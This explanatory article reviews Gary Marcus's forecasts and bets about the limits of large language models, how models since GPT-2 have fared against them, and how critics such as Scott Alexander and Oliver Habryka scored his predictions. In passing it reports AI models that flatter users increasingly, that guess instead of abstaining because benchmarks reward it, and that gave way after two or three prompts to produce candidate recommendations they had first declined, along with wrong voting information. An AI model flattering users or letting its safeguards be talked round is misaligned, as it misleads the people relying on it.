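# Gary Marcus's forecasts and bets about the limits of large language models

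## Marcus's case against large language models

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist, professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University, and a persistent critic of the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He founded the machine-learning company Geometric Intelligence, which Uber bought in 2016, and wrote *Rebooting AI* (2019) with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who has worked with him on many of his tests of AI systems. Marcus has publicly forecast what these systems will fail to do and offered to bet money on some of his forecasts.

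Most of the forecasts concern large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a program with a huge number of adjustable internal values called parameters. Training tunes these values until the program is good at predicting how a text continues. A network that does this well enough can also answer questions, write essays and produce code. It sometimes makes fluent statements, called hallucinations, that are false or have no basis in its sources.

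Developers have improved LLMs largely by scaling up computing power, data and parameters. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had roughly a billion parameters, and its successor GPT-3 had 175 billion. More recently, developers have built reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Benjamin Todd (2025), in *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, describes these as LLMs with a lot of extra reinforcement learning (training by reward), which do better on some tasks because they can double-check their work.

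Several AI companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the long term. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, a 2022 open letter that offered Musk a bet, Marcus defined AGI as flexible and general intelligence that is at least as resourceful and reliable as a human's. He doubts that scaling will lead to AGI and instead favours neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or logic.

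### Common cases and rare ones

The argument grew out of a 1997 experiment, which Marcus (2018) recounts in *Deep Learning*, a critique of neural networks with many layers. He trained small networks to return whatever number they were given, so that 12 should produce 12. The numbers were written in binary, and the training set contained only even ones. The networks learned these and also handled some even numbers that were not in the training set, such as 6 and 14, but they failed on every odd number. Given 15, which is 1111 in binary, a network would return 14, or 1110. Even numbers in binary always end in 0, so the networks had never had to produce a 1 in the last place during training. A person infers the rule "copy every digit" and applies it to the last digit too.

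Marcus calls the first ability interpolation, filling in between known examples, and the missing one extrapolation, going beyond them. Adding units or layers did not help the networks extrapolate. The networks were tiny, as Marcus acknowledges, and applying the result to a modern LLM relies on analogy. The experiment also doesn't rule out the obvious remedy of adding some odd numbers to the training data. Scaling applies that remedy with vastly more data, so his argument depends largely on whether the world contains too many kinds of unfamiliar cases for training data to cover.

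In a 2016 interview for the website Edge, *Is Big Data Taking Us Closer to the Deeper Questions*, Marcus used driverless cars to illustrate the limits of learning from data. He said they were terrific in clear weather in Palo Alto but had difficulty with snow, rain or anything they hadn't encountered before. Six years later he quoted the passage to Musk and explained that data on everyday situations is plentiful, so progress on them is fast and gives a misleading impression of how much is left. There is very little data on each unusual situation (outliers, or the "long tail"), but the number of such situations is endless. He argued that people manage because they can reason about things they have never encountered.

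His best-known essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), describes a Tesla in self-driving mode that came upon a person holding up a stop sign in the middle of the road. The car recognized neither the person, who was partly hidden behind the sign, nor the sign, which was not in its usual place at the roadside. The human driver had to take over.

In the same essay, Marcus disputed the claim that more data and bigger models would fix this. OpenAI researchers had found in 2020 that language models improve predictably with scale. Marcus objected that the models were getting better at predicting words, which is not the same as comprehension. He added that such "scaling laws" are observed trends and might stop, as the trend in computer chips arguably had. He also cited research from DeepMind and Google in which larger models became more fluent without a matching gain in truthfulness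 or common sense.

On Marcus's account, large language models lack something like a video game's record of where each character is and what it is carrying. In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) argued that an AI system needs such an internal model of the world, a way to update it, and general knowledge to reason with. Without these, systems would "forever resemble GPT-2", right in many cases but never dependable. Symbols suit the job because a rule such as x = y + 2 works for every value of y, including values never seen before. Marcus's evidence in 2022 included a 2021 contest at NetHack, a game that builds a new dungeon each time it is played. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entry by three to one. This single contest shows that symbols were ahead on one task at the time, but it can't show that neural networks would never catch up.

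Marcus's claims in these writings are more moderate than readers often assume. In the 2018 paper, he describes deep learning as "one tool among many", a power screwdriver for someone who also needs hammers and wrenches, and sees no need to abandon it. In the 2016 interview, he allows that all the problems he lists "can be solved eventually", perhaps in ten years and perhaps in fifty. The "wall" essay is milder than its title, since in it he writes that we "may already be running into scaling limits". He later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not get to AGI. That claim could hold even if LLMs improve a great deal, though the title gave people reason to judge it by whether progress stopped.

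### The exchange with Scott Alexander

Marcus had published lists of easy questions that GPT-2 got wrong and, later with Davis, ones that GPT-3 got wrong. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander tried some of these questions on a newer version of GPT-3 for Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*. The new model got between five and seven right out of nine that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly the answers were marked. Alexander scored it 4.5 out of six on questions the original GPT-3 had failed. He described a cycle in which Marcus finds a failure, someone builds a bigger model that no longer fails, and Marcus finds a slightly harder failure. He added that none of this proved Marcus wrong about what AI ultimately needs.

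Marcus replied in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that some of the examples had been fixed but the general problems had not. He and Davis had sorted the GPT-3 failures they had found into errors in biological, physical, social and practical reasoning, errors in tracking objects and people, and non sequiturs. He saw no sign that any of these kinds of failure had gone away.

Marcus and Alexander each took the results of one prompt as support for his own view. In the prompt, the speaker dropped some clothes off at the dry cleaner's yesterday, has yet to pick them up, and asks where they are. GPT-2 answered "at my mom's house", GPT-3 in 2020 replied that it had a lot of clothes, and the 2022 version answered correctly. Alexander concluded that a problem said to require real understanding had required only a better model of the same kind. Marcus had meant the prompt as just one test of the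 ability to keep track of things, and the 2022 model still failed other such tests. For example, when told that Peter had invited friends to dinner at his own house, it continued the story with Peter phoning the waiting guests to say he couldn't make it.

That example comes from a larger rerun. In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) tested the newer model on 80 of their old prompts, including those the old model had got right. They counted 50% of the answers as successes, up from 45% in 2020. They pointed out that Alexander had retested only past failures, so he could detect improvement but not decline. Some answers did get worse. For a prompt in which six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join, GPT-3's answer changed from seven, which is correct, to five.

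The objection to Alexander's method is sound. These models pick their words partly at random, so rerunning only the failures will produce some correct answers even if nothing has changed. But the rerun also has weaknesses. Davis and Marcus were grading a test of their own thesis, and they graded strictly. They failed one sensible answer about soup without a spoon because it suggested asking for a fork. With samples of this size, a five-point gap could easily arise by chance, but it is also consistent with a true improvement of fifteen points. Davis and Marcus themselves noted that bizarre answers had become much rarer.

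Later models settled the narrower question in Alexander's favour. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, reports that GPT-4 answered all 15 of the prompts correctly. Commenters suspected that the prompts, by then famous, were in the training data, but one reworded a couple of them and found that GPT-4 did just as well. Another posed what seems the better challenge, arguing that if a whole class of problems stays hard for LLMs, someone should be able to build a test of it that successive models keep failing.

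*Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "Another offered a better challenge: if a whole class of problems stays hard for LLMs, someone should be able to build a test of it that model after model keeps failing."*

The deeper disagreement is about where a model of the world comes from. In a second Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander suggested that people build theirs out of pattern-matching, given enough brainpower and practice, and that a large enough network might do the same. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% against GPT-3's 63%, yet nobody concludes that five-year-olds lack some essential component. One child is weak evidence, and Alexander called himself close to 50-50 on the theory, but he objected that Marcus seemed to have ruled it out. Marcus answered in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* that he had offered "evidence (not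 proof)", and by then both men were giving odds.

| Alexander's forecast | Alexander's probability | Marcus's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030, a deep-learning language model significantly better than those of 2022, by Marcus's own admission | 97% | Basically agrees |
| Before 2030, one that makes few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning | 66% | Too vague, since a hybrid might count |
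| AGI, when it comes, will descend in some important way from the deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% | "Descendant" is too soft |
| The same, with no shift to deliberately added neurosymbolic systems | 66% | Accepts the bet; 80% that AI will need symbols |
| The same, with no further paradigm shift beyond the bare minimum | 40% | Accepts the bet; 90% that AI needs a shift |

### Persistent errors and missing abilities

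Marcus had also offered Alexander a bet that, given a day with GPT-4, he and Davis would still find lots of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning. Alexander turned it down because he expected the same thing. They could agree on this and still disagree about nearly everything else, because predicting that models will still make a certain kind of error is different from predicting that they will be unable to do the task.

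The first forecast is very easy to win, because it could come true even if models improved enormously. If a model fails only one prompt in a hundred, someone who tries 300 independent prompts has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of seeing at least one failure.

The second kind is riskier. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked what a much larger GPT-10 would still do poorly without new ideas, Marcus named understanding whole novels and films, including the characters' motives and when to laugh. He said he would post a video admitting he was wrong if a merely bigger GPT-3 managed that. Even this test depends largely on reliability, meaning how consistently a system gets a task right. One good answer about one novel shows that the ability exists, but judging whether it is dependable requires measuring the error rate and deciding what rate is good enough.

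Scoring a forecast requires a date, resolution criteria (rules set in advance for deciding whether it came true), a judge and a stated probability. Alexander's 97% forecast has most of these. It expires in 2030 and names Marcus as the judge, but the phrase "significantly better" is vague. Alexander's last three forecasts have no deadline because they can't be resolved until AGI arrives.

The claim that AI needs a paradigm shift also doesn't supply a date. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, from May 2026, Alexander accepted the claim for the sake of argument and asked how long a shift would take. He used Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb by which the expected wait grows with the time already elapsed. If the last breakthrough came T years ago, the chance of another within t years is t/(T + t). The transformer, the design behind modern LLMs, was nine years old, so the chance of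 another breakthrough within three years was 25%. This is a crude estimate from a single interval, but it shows that someone can accept Marcus's diagnosis and still expect AGI soon.

A stated probability lets a reader tell a confident mistake from a cautious one. The Brier score, a common measure, is the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 for true and 0 for false, so lower scores are better. Alexander's 97% forecast scores 0.0009 if it comes true and 0.94 if it doesn't. Marcus gave no probability with his offer on GPT-4, put no number on "lots" and left the terms to be negotiated.

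## Forecasts about GPT-4, GPT-5 and hallucination

On 25 December 2022, less than a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Marcus published seven "dark predictions" about the company's next model in *What to Expect When You’re Expecting … GPT-4*. He also guaranteed that "minds will be blown", so he expected a big improvement, but with familiar faults remaining. GPT-4 was rumoured to have essentially the same architecture as GPT-3, and he inferred that it would still lack an internal model of how the world works.

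Marcus did not say what would prove each prediction wrong. The table supplies a plausible condition for each, and its verdicts depend on those conditions.

| Marcus's prediction | What would have refuted it | GPT-4 in 2023 | Models of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It will be hard to control and make many stupid, unpredictable errors | Only rare errors, of a kind users can foresee | Held | Holds in a weaker form |
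| 2. Its reasoning about the physical world, minds and mathematics will be unreliable, and so will its medical advice | Dependable answers to long, unfamiliar problems | Held | Outdated for mathematics, less clear elsewhere |
| 3. Hallucinations will be common and easy to induce, with safeguards either too weak or too strong | Few hallucinations, even when users try to cause them | Held | Holds, at lower rates |
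| 4. Other programs will not be able to rely on its output | Working products that act on its output | Partly held | Failed for coding agents |
| 5. It will not be AGI or, unaided, beat Meta's program Cicero at the game Diplomacy, drive a car reliably or run a versatile robot | One model that does such things without aids | Held | Holds on Marcus's definition of AGI |
| 6. Alignment, or getting AI to act on human values, will remain unsolved | A model that reliably keeps to shared values | Held | Holds |
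| 7. LLMs will be only part of AGI, which will need more structure, and research will shift that way within a decade | AGI from scaling alone, or no shift by the end of 2032 | Too early to tell | Disputed |

### Lasting errors and new abilities

Predictions 1, 2, 3 and 6 are mainly about errors that would persist. Such predictions are easily won, and phrases such as "occasionally" and "a significant number" do not specify an error rate. Predictions 4 and 5 are about ability, which is riskier to predict.

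When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, Marcus called it both "amazing" and "a failure" in Communications of the ACM. He praised its results on exams such as the LSAT, but said it had solved none of the core problems of truthfulness and reliability. Hallucination remained "rampant" in Microsoft's search engine Bing, which used GPT-4. Marcus was judging his own forecast, but he could point out that OpenAI's account of the model's limits resembled his.

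Marcus had predicted that GPT-4 would solve many items from earlier tests but make mistakes in longer scenarios, so its success on his old GPT-3 prompts was roughly what he expected and can't settle whether he was right. Benjamin Todd's 2025 LessWrong post is a stronger challenge because it deals with failures Marcus had found only a week earlier. Marcus had asked ChatGPT for a table of every US state with its population, area and median household income, and the model left some states out. Todd noticed that Marcus had used the free version, which ran the older model GPT-4o. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, available for $20 a month, listed all 50 states and made none of the other mistakes Marcus had spotted. Todd expected that some figures were still wrong, and he agreed with Marcus that AI agents did not yet work well.

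By late 2026, simple errors were much rarer. In November, Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, which asks a model easy questions repeatedly and gives credit only if every answer is right. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with a perfect record on just over 92% of question families. When one correct answer was enough, the top twelve models all scored at least 99.3%, so they can answer nearly all of these questions but don't always do so. Since a single wrong answer fails a whole family, probably well below 8% of Astra's individual answers were wrong.

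Particular faults in language models often don't last. Owen Queen of Stanford University and a colleague collected 50 widely cited quirks and gave the original prompts to 20 newer models. Gubailovsky (2026) reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news article on the study, that nearly half of the quirks had practically vanished, on average about 16 months after publication. Three had grown stronger, including the tendency to flatter users. Another quirk, a stereotyped description of Black women as "resilient", lasted more than three years. Both findings support Marcus's prediction about alignment, which included hidden bias.

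Of the weaknesses Marcus described, mathematical reasoning has improved the most. In March 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI. One solved problem doesn't give an error rate, but it is much harder than the arithmetic that models got wrong in 2022.

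Coding agents are the clearest test of whether other programs can rely on a model's output. In an agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code, the model issues commands, ordinary software carries them out, and the model reads the results before issuing more. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes one case in Computational Complexity's *LEAPing into the Future of Coding* (2026). Bernard Sufrin, an emeritus fellow at Oxford, wanted to hire a student to build a point-and-click program for teaching logic, and said AI couldn't do it. Fortnow gave Claude a one-line prompt, and about an hour later they had a working prototype.

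Read strictly, Marcus's forecast is still defensible. He wrote that nobody would be able to "simply and directly" connect GPT-4 to a database with predictable results, and an agent can work without meeting that standard because it can detect a failed command and try again. But he also predicted that people building virtual assistants would find the models too unreliable at turning a user's words into what the user wanted. For programming, at least, that stopped being true within about three years.

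The prediction that GPT-4 would not be AGI was safe, and in May 2026 Marcus (2026) described Claude Code as "still not AGI" too. His examples exclude any model that uses "external aids", which is a demanding condition. Cicero itself combines a language model with a separate planning program.

### The GPT-5 release

Marcus had correctly forecast that GPT-5 would not arrive in 2024. In late July 2025, shortly before its release, he published *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-5*, which repeated the seven predictions from his GPT-4 essay. He revealed only at the end that he had taken almost every word from that essay, replacing the model's name and trimming a few lines. "I was right on the money then," he added. The trimmed lines included the warning about medical advice. He also added "agents" to the products whose builders he predicted would run into trouble, just as coding agents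 were starting to work.

The point of the reuse is that the same faults had lasted through two and a half years of development. The wording is too loose to show how much less common they had become, because it could be true at very different error rates.

At the launch on 7 August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared GPT-3 to a high school student and GPT-4o to a college student, and called GPT-5 "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything". Users found errors within hours. *GPT-5 failed the hype test*, a press review of the launch, mentions a US map with states called "New Jefst" and "Krizona". People who had used the chatbot for emotional support found the new model cold. Newport notes in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* that more than 4,000 users signed a petition for the return of GPT-4o. OpenAI brought it back. Newport thought GPT-5 was slightly better than earlier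 models in some uses and worse in others.

On 9 August, Marcus called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". In *GPT-5* he reported that the model still had trouble following the rules of chess and still confused parts and wholes when making images. Some defenders replied that GPT-5 was using an older model to make images. He conceded that it was "not a terrible model" and had answered several of his first questions correctly. He said the prediction he had got "most deeply wrong" was that OpenAI would save the name GPT-5 for something remarkable.

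His harshest comparison was with Grok 4, a rival released the month before. He judged GPT-5 barely better overall and found that it did worse on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles. But companies had released many models since GPT-4, so comparing GPT-5 with the latest rival makes the progress since GPT-4 look small. Some measured gains were large. On one OpenAI test of factual knowledge, a small GPT-5 model gave about a third as many wrong answers as an earlier small model. Progress also continued after the launch. On an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks, GPT-5 scores 150 and Claude Opus 4.7, from April 2026, scores 156, although the margins of error overlap.

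Marcus concluded that "pure scaling simply isn't the path to AGI". GPT-5 did fall well short of Altman's description, but one disappointing release is weak evidence about scaling. Marcus himself complained that companies reveal nothing about how they train their models, and without that information outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI scaled up GPT-5.

### Why models hallucinate, and how often

Marcus has repeated his forecast about hallucination more than any other, and he later predicted that there would be "no robust solution". Checking this forecast requires an error rate, which depends heavily on the test used.

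OpenAI's SimpleQA consists of short factual questions with a single right answer, and a model may decline to answer. The company compared two small reasoning models in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025):

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined to answer | 1% | 52% |

The newer model was no more accurate, but it guessed far less. More than half of the answers it gave were still wrong (26 out of 48). Other versions of GPT-5 did worse. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports hallucination rates of 49% for an August 2025 version and 52% for an October one.

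Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the research paper behind OpenAI's article, trace the problem to two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Suppose someone then uses it to sort statements into valid ones and errors, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. A model that seldom generated errors would be good at this, so if the sorting is hard, the model must also generate errors. The paper proves that

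error rate in generation ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures the model's miscalibration, or how far its probabilities depart from those in the training data. Both corrections are often small. For example, a person's birthday has 364 wrong dates for one right date.

Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the result implies that the model will hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays after pretraining, even if the training data contain no errors.

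Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most benchmarks discourage this by giving one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to penalize confident errors. If a wrong answer lost one point, guessing would raise the expected score only when the guess had a better than even chance of being right.

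The paper supports Marcus's forecast by explaining why hallucination has lasted, but it supports his diagnosis less well because the proof doesn't depend on the transformer or on predicting the next word. A different architecture would face the same limit if trained to match the same text. OpenAI also denies that hallucinations are inevitable, since a model can abstain. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarizes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no LLM can be free of hallucination on all inputs. They count any departure from the correct answer as a hallucination, which seems to leave no room for abstaining and may explain the apparent contradiction with OpenAI's position.

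Models have improved rapidly on AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that does penalize errors. It has 6,000 expert-level questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and its index subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero when it launched the benchmark in November 2025, so they were right barely more often than wrong. By late 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* ranking with 54. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% correctly and scored 46, which implies that it got about 22% wrong. In the Stanford retest, the newest models hardly ever invented references to papers.

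Chatbots do less well on practical questions whose answers change. Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, the Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots on real voters' questions for a nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) covered the study for NPR. In October, 14% of the answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 6% had errors that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline. Bot Mutiny's summary of the NPR story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), gives error rates of one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been off because the testers partly used a developer interface. The nonprofit said it had compared this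 interface with the public website and found similar results.

NPR also tested the safeguards against political advice. All five chatbots at first declined to recommend candidates, but four produced lists after two or three prompts. This is close to Marcus's prediction about weak safeguards.

Results in other election tests depend heavily on what counts as an error. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found fault with 29% of answers, but more than half of these were only incomplete or unclear, and 12% were inaccurate or outdated. CyberScoop reported that in follow-up tests in three states, the error rates of two models had dropped to zero, although ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor were incomplete 89% of the time. Schaul and Duncan's *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Washington Post, 2026) examined more than 3,000 guides covering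 every US county. The errors included a Missouri Senate race that didn't exist. Many errors came from false information on websites that also looked AI-generated, so a better memory for facts would not have prevented them.

Hallucination rates have fallen on most tests that allow comparison over time. One exception is an audit of leading chatbots by the company NewsGuard. The chatbots repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). "No robust solution" still holds in December 2026, since even leading models give confident wrong answers often enough that users must check anything important. The phrase would be misleading only if taken to mean there had been no progress.

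### Whether tool use vindicates hybrids

Marcus's last prediction was that trustworthy AI would need a more structured architecture. Models now routinely run code and use proof checkers, and the debate is now about whether this makes them neurosymbolic. In formalization, a person or a model rewrites a mathematical proof in a language such as Lean. A program then checks each step by fixed rules and rejects invalid ones, so people can trust the finished proof without trusting the model. Galois, a company that specializes in such methods, reports in *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* that Claude Code can complete many complex proof steps independently but still needs a human "project manager".

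Marcus counts such systems as hybrids. He made this argument in July 2025 in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* and extended it in April 2026 in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, after Claude Code's source code leaked. He pointed to a 3,167-line file consisting largely of if-then rules with 486 branch points. He thinks Anthropic wrote these rules because it couldn't trust a pure LLM to match patterns exactly, and that Claude Code succeeded because of this symbolic part, not because of scaling. In May, Marcus (2026) called the labs' use of such tools "absolute vindication" of what he had argued for 30 years.

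Advocates of neural networks can reply that they always expected networks to use tools, and that a programmer's use of a compiler doesn't show that the programmer's brain must contain one. In Claude Code, the LLM decides what to do and writes the code, while most of the symbolic part is ordinary software. Nearly all software contains if-then rules, so if such rules are enough to make a system neurosymbolic, almost any product built on an LLM would qualify. One sympathetic reader of the April essay pointed out that OpenAI had screened GPT-3's output with simple string matching, which would make even that system a hybrid.

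Some prominent opponents of hybrids seem to object to rules that people build into the learning system itself, not to tools such as calculators, which a network can learn to call without any such rules. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake", and Yann LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with neural-network learning, as Scientific American reported.

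Marcus's 2022 wording gives some support to each side. He forecast that AI would incorporate "explicit tools for reasoning and planning", and today's agents fit that well. But he also called for new architectures with explicit knowledge and world models "at their very core", whereas the symbolic code in Claude Code surrounds the network. Marcus himself described the approach as a starting point and not a panacea in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*.

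Running an older, weaker LLM inside the same software would test Marcus's claim about why Claude Code works. If the older model did nearly as well as the current one, the symbolic part would be the main reason it works, but if it did much worse, the improvement in the network would have mattered at least as much. Marcus's essay doesn't include this comparison.

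## Yearly forecasts and how others scored them

Marcus's yearly lists can be checked on a set date, unlike most of his forecasts about GPT-4 and GPT-5. On 10 March 2024 he posted seven forecasts for that year. He expected seven to ten models at GPT-4's level but no massive advance (either no GPT-5 or a disappointing one). Companies would fight price wars, and none would have much of a "moat", an advantage competitors can't easily copy. Nobody would find a robust solution to hallucination. He also forecast "modest lasting corporate adoption" and modest profits, split among seven to ten companies.

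In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus judged all seven forecasts "pretty much right on the money", with a "possible asterisk" for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had announced in December 2024 but not yet released. He gave himself only partial credit for another forecast, that people would see 2024 as the year of AI disillusionment, and said AI-generated misinformation had done less harm than he feared. He also said he had been "flat out wrong about investors". He had doubted that OpenAI would get another big funding round, but it got one at a valuation of over $150 billion.

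### Habryka's scoring of the 2024 list

Marcus asked Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, for a critique of the list. Habryka inverted each forecast, judged whether the original or the inverted version fitted 2024 better, and gave it a mark between 0 and 1.

| Marcus's forecast for 2024 | Habryka's mark | Habryka's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Seven to ten GPT-4-level models | 0.35 | There were more than 20, from over ten companies |
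| No massive advance | 0 | Reasoning models were one |
| Price wars | 1 | Competition on price was aggressive, though the best models stayed expensive |
| Very little moat | 0.8 | Ambiguous, since the leading companies had all kept their places |
| No robust solution to hallucination | 1 | Plainly right |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 0 | Adoption was among the fastest of any technology in US history |
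| Modest profits, split seven to ten ways | 0.1 | Nvidia made enormous profits, and few companies shared in the rest |
| **Total** | **3.25** | |

Habryka thought a total of 4 would also be defensible, but that 5 would be "seriously stretching things". His score and Marcus's differ by 3.75 points. The forecasts on a massive advance and on adoption together account for 2 points of the difference, profits for 0.9, the number of models for 0.65 and the moat for 0.2.

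Inverting a vague forecast such as "modest adoption" is useful because the forecast can't fail until someone specifies what would contradict it. But the score then depends on which opposite the scorer picks. Habryka's opposite of modest adoption was either almost no adoption or some of the fastest in US history, which leaves out growth that is fast but not among the fastest.

Habryka counted both very high and very low returns as the opposite of the modest profits Marcus had forecast. Marcus accused him of "inventing [his] own definition" by including Nvidia, which sells chips to the companies that build the models. One commenter who disagreed with Marcus on other points agreed with him about Nvidia. Even without Nvidia, though, the forecast was wrong as written because it was too generous to the AI companies, most of which had lost money by Marcus's own account.

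To count the models, Habryka used Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least as much computing power as GPT-4, which is an imperfect measure of ability. Marcus replied that hardly any such models existed when he made the forecast and that the forecast had surprised people. A commenter answered that people who followed Nvidia's production plans had expected dozens by mid-2023, and that Marcus would have won the point if he had said "seven or more".

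### Whether reasoning models were a massive advance

Habryka called reasoning models the biggest advance since roughly the transformer. OpenAI published o3's test results in December 2024, which suggested to him that the model had largely finished training by then.

This mark annoyed Marcus most. He said that almost everyone had thought GPT-5 was imminent, that he had taken a risk by saying otherwise, and that GPT-5 was his "explicit specific yardstick". In January 2024, prediction market traders put the chance of GPT-5 arriving before 2025 at 76%, which supports his account of the mood at the time. That estimate has a Brier score of 0.58, while a forecast of 30% would have scored 0.09.

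The forecast's wording gives Marcus less support. It mentions GPT-5 only in brackets, after the claim that there would be no massive advance, and the brackets also allow for a disappointing GPT-5 release. Whether GPT-5 came out therefore doesn't settle whether the forecast was right. A commenter added that, under Marcus's reading, OpenAI could have made the forecast false just by calling one of its reasoning models GPT-5.

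Several commenters took Marcus's side. One had grown steadily more doubtful about LLM progress during 2024. Another had found that reasoning models failed in much the same ways as other models, and about as often, and suspected OpenAI had released them to distract investors from the lack of a better base model. A third doubted that the December results counted, because the o3 OpenAI eventually released was apparently a different model. But OpenAI released another reasoning model, o1-pro, that December, and it beat GPT-4 Turbo by wide margins on tests of science, mathematics and programming.

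Half a point seems fairer than either 0 or 1. Marcus was right about GPT-5 when most forecasters were wrong, but he missed the development that mattered more. One commenter suggested he could have predicted that no system released in 2024 would improve on GPT-4 through scaled-up pretraining as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. That would have been clearly correct, though the commenter thought it would also have been fairly uncontroversial.

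### Whether company trials count as adoption

As evidence on adoption, Habryka said that every corporation was trying to put AI into its products. Marcus replied that many had tried it, "but proofs of concept are not adoption", and several commenters agreed that attempts differ from lasting use.

The figures commenters cited don't settle the matter. Surveys by the US Census Bureau and the Chamber of Commerce implied that business use was growing by more than 70% a year, but rapid growth from a small base is compatible with modest adoption. The consultancy Bain provided better evidence against Marcus. It reported that the average number of AI uses in production, excluding trials, doubled between October 2023 and December 2024.

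The phrase is also ambiguous. Habryka read it as adoption that would be both modest and lasting, but conceded that Marcus may have meant that only a modest share of the adoption would last. If so, nobody could have scored it at the end of 2024. Giving this forecast half a point as well would bring Habryka's total to 4.25.

Marcus called the critique "incredibly uncharitable" and said he would answer in more detail if someone made a balanced study of his predictions going back to 1998. Another reader said Marcus should attach numbers to his forecasts or tie them to forecasting-site questions that already have clear rules.

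### The 2025 list

Marcus labeled 17 of his 25 forecasts for 2025 as high confidence, six as medium and two as low. He gave no probabilities, but the labels still show which misses should count most against him.

Marcus forecast with high confidence that there would be no AGI and that AI models would earn modest profits or none. He expected unreliability, hallucinations and reasoning errors to continue to "haunt" generative AI. He also predicted that companies would endlessly hype agents that were far from reliable, "except possibly in very narrow use cases". AI would replace few if any radiologists and less than 10% of the workforce, he wrote, and driverless cars would operate in only a modest number of cities. His other forecasts covered humanoid robots, weak US regulation, copyright lawsuits and power consumption.

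In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counted 16 of these 17 as correct. That is believable, but many were only predictions that something already happening would continue, and lawsuits in progress rarely all end within a year. The threshold for jobs was also very safe, since, as a reader of the list pointed out, even 5 to 10% unemployment from AI would be massive in a single year.

The items that contradicted someone else's forecast are more informative. Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025. Sam Altman said that agents would join the workforce in 2025, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that AI would make radiologists obsolete. Marcus disagreed with all three forecasts and was right. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks them all as missed.

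Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* reached a similar conclusion about agents. In one of his examples, ChatGPT Agent spent 14 minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu. Newport also wrote that programming was the exception, because other kinds of work had no equivalent of Claude Code. It is doubtful that programming is a "very narrow" use, given how much of the economy depends on software.

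The most precise forecast was that no single system would solve more than four of ten tasks by the end of 2025. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had chosen the tasks for a bet. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor marked the forecast correct, judging that AI could perhaps pass the reading comprehension task but could not pass any four. Traders on the prediction market Manifold at one point gave a 28% chance that some AI would solve more than four. They therefore favoured Marcus's side, but this outcome was less certain than continued lawsuits.

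Most of the forecasts for 2025 that Jessica Taylor graded had overestimated AI progress, though Taylor notes that people who make striking short-term forecasts are more likely to be optimists. Skepticism generally worked well that year, but Taylor had expected models to keep failing at a certain kind of word puzzle, and reasoning models proved that wrong.

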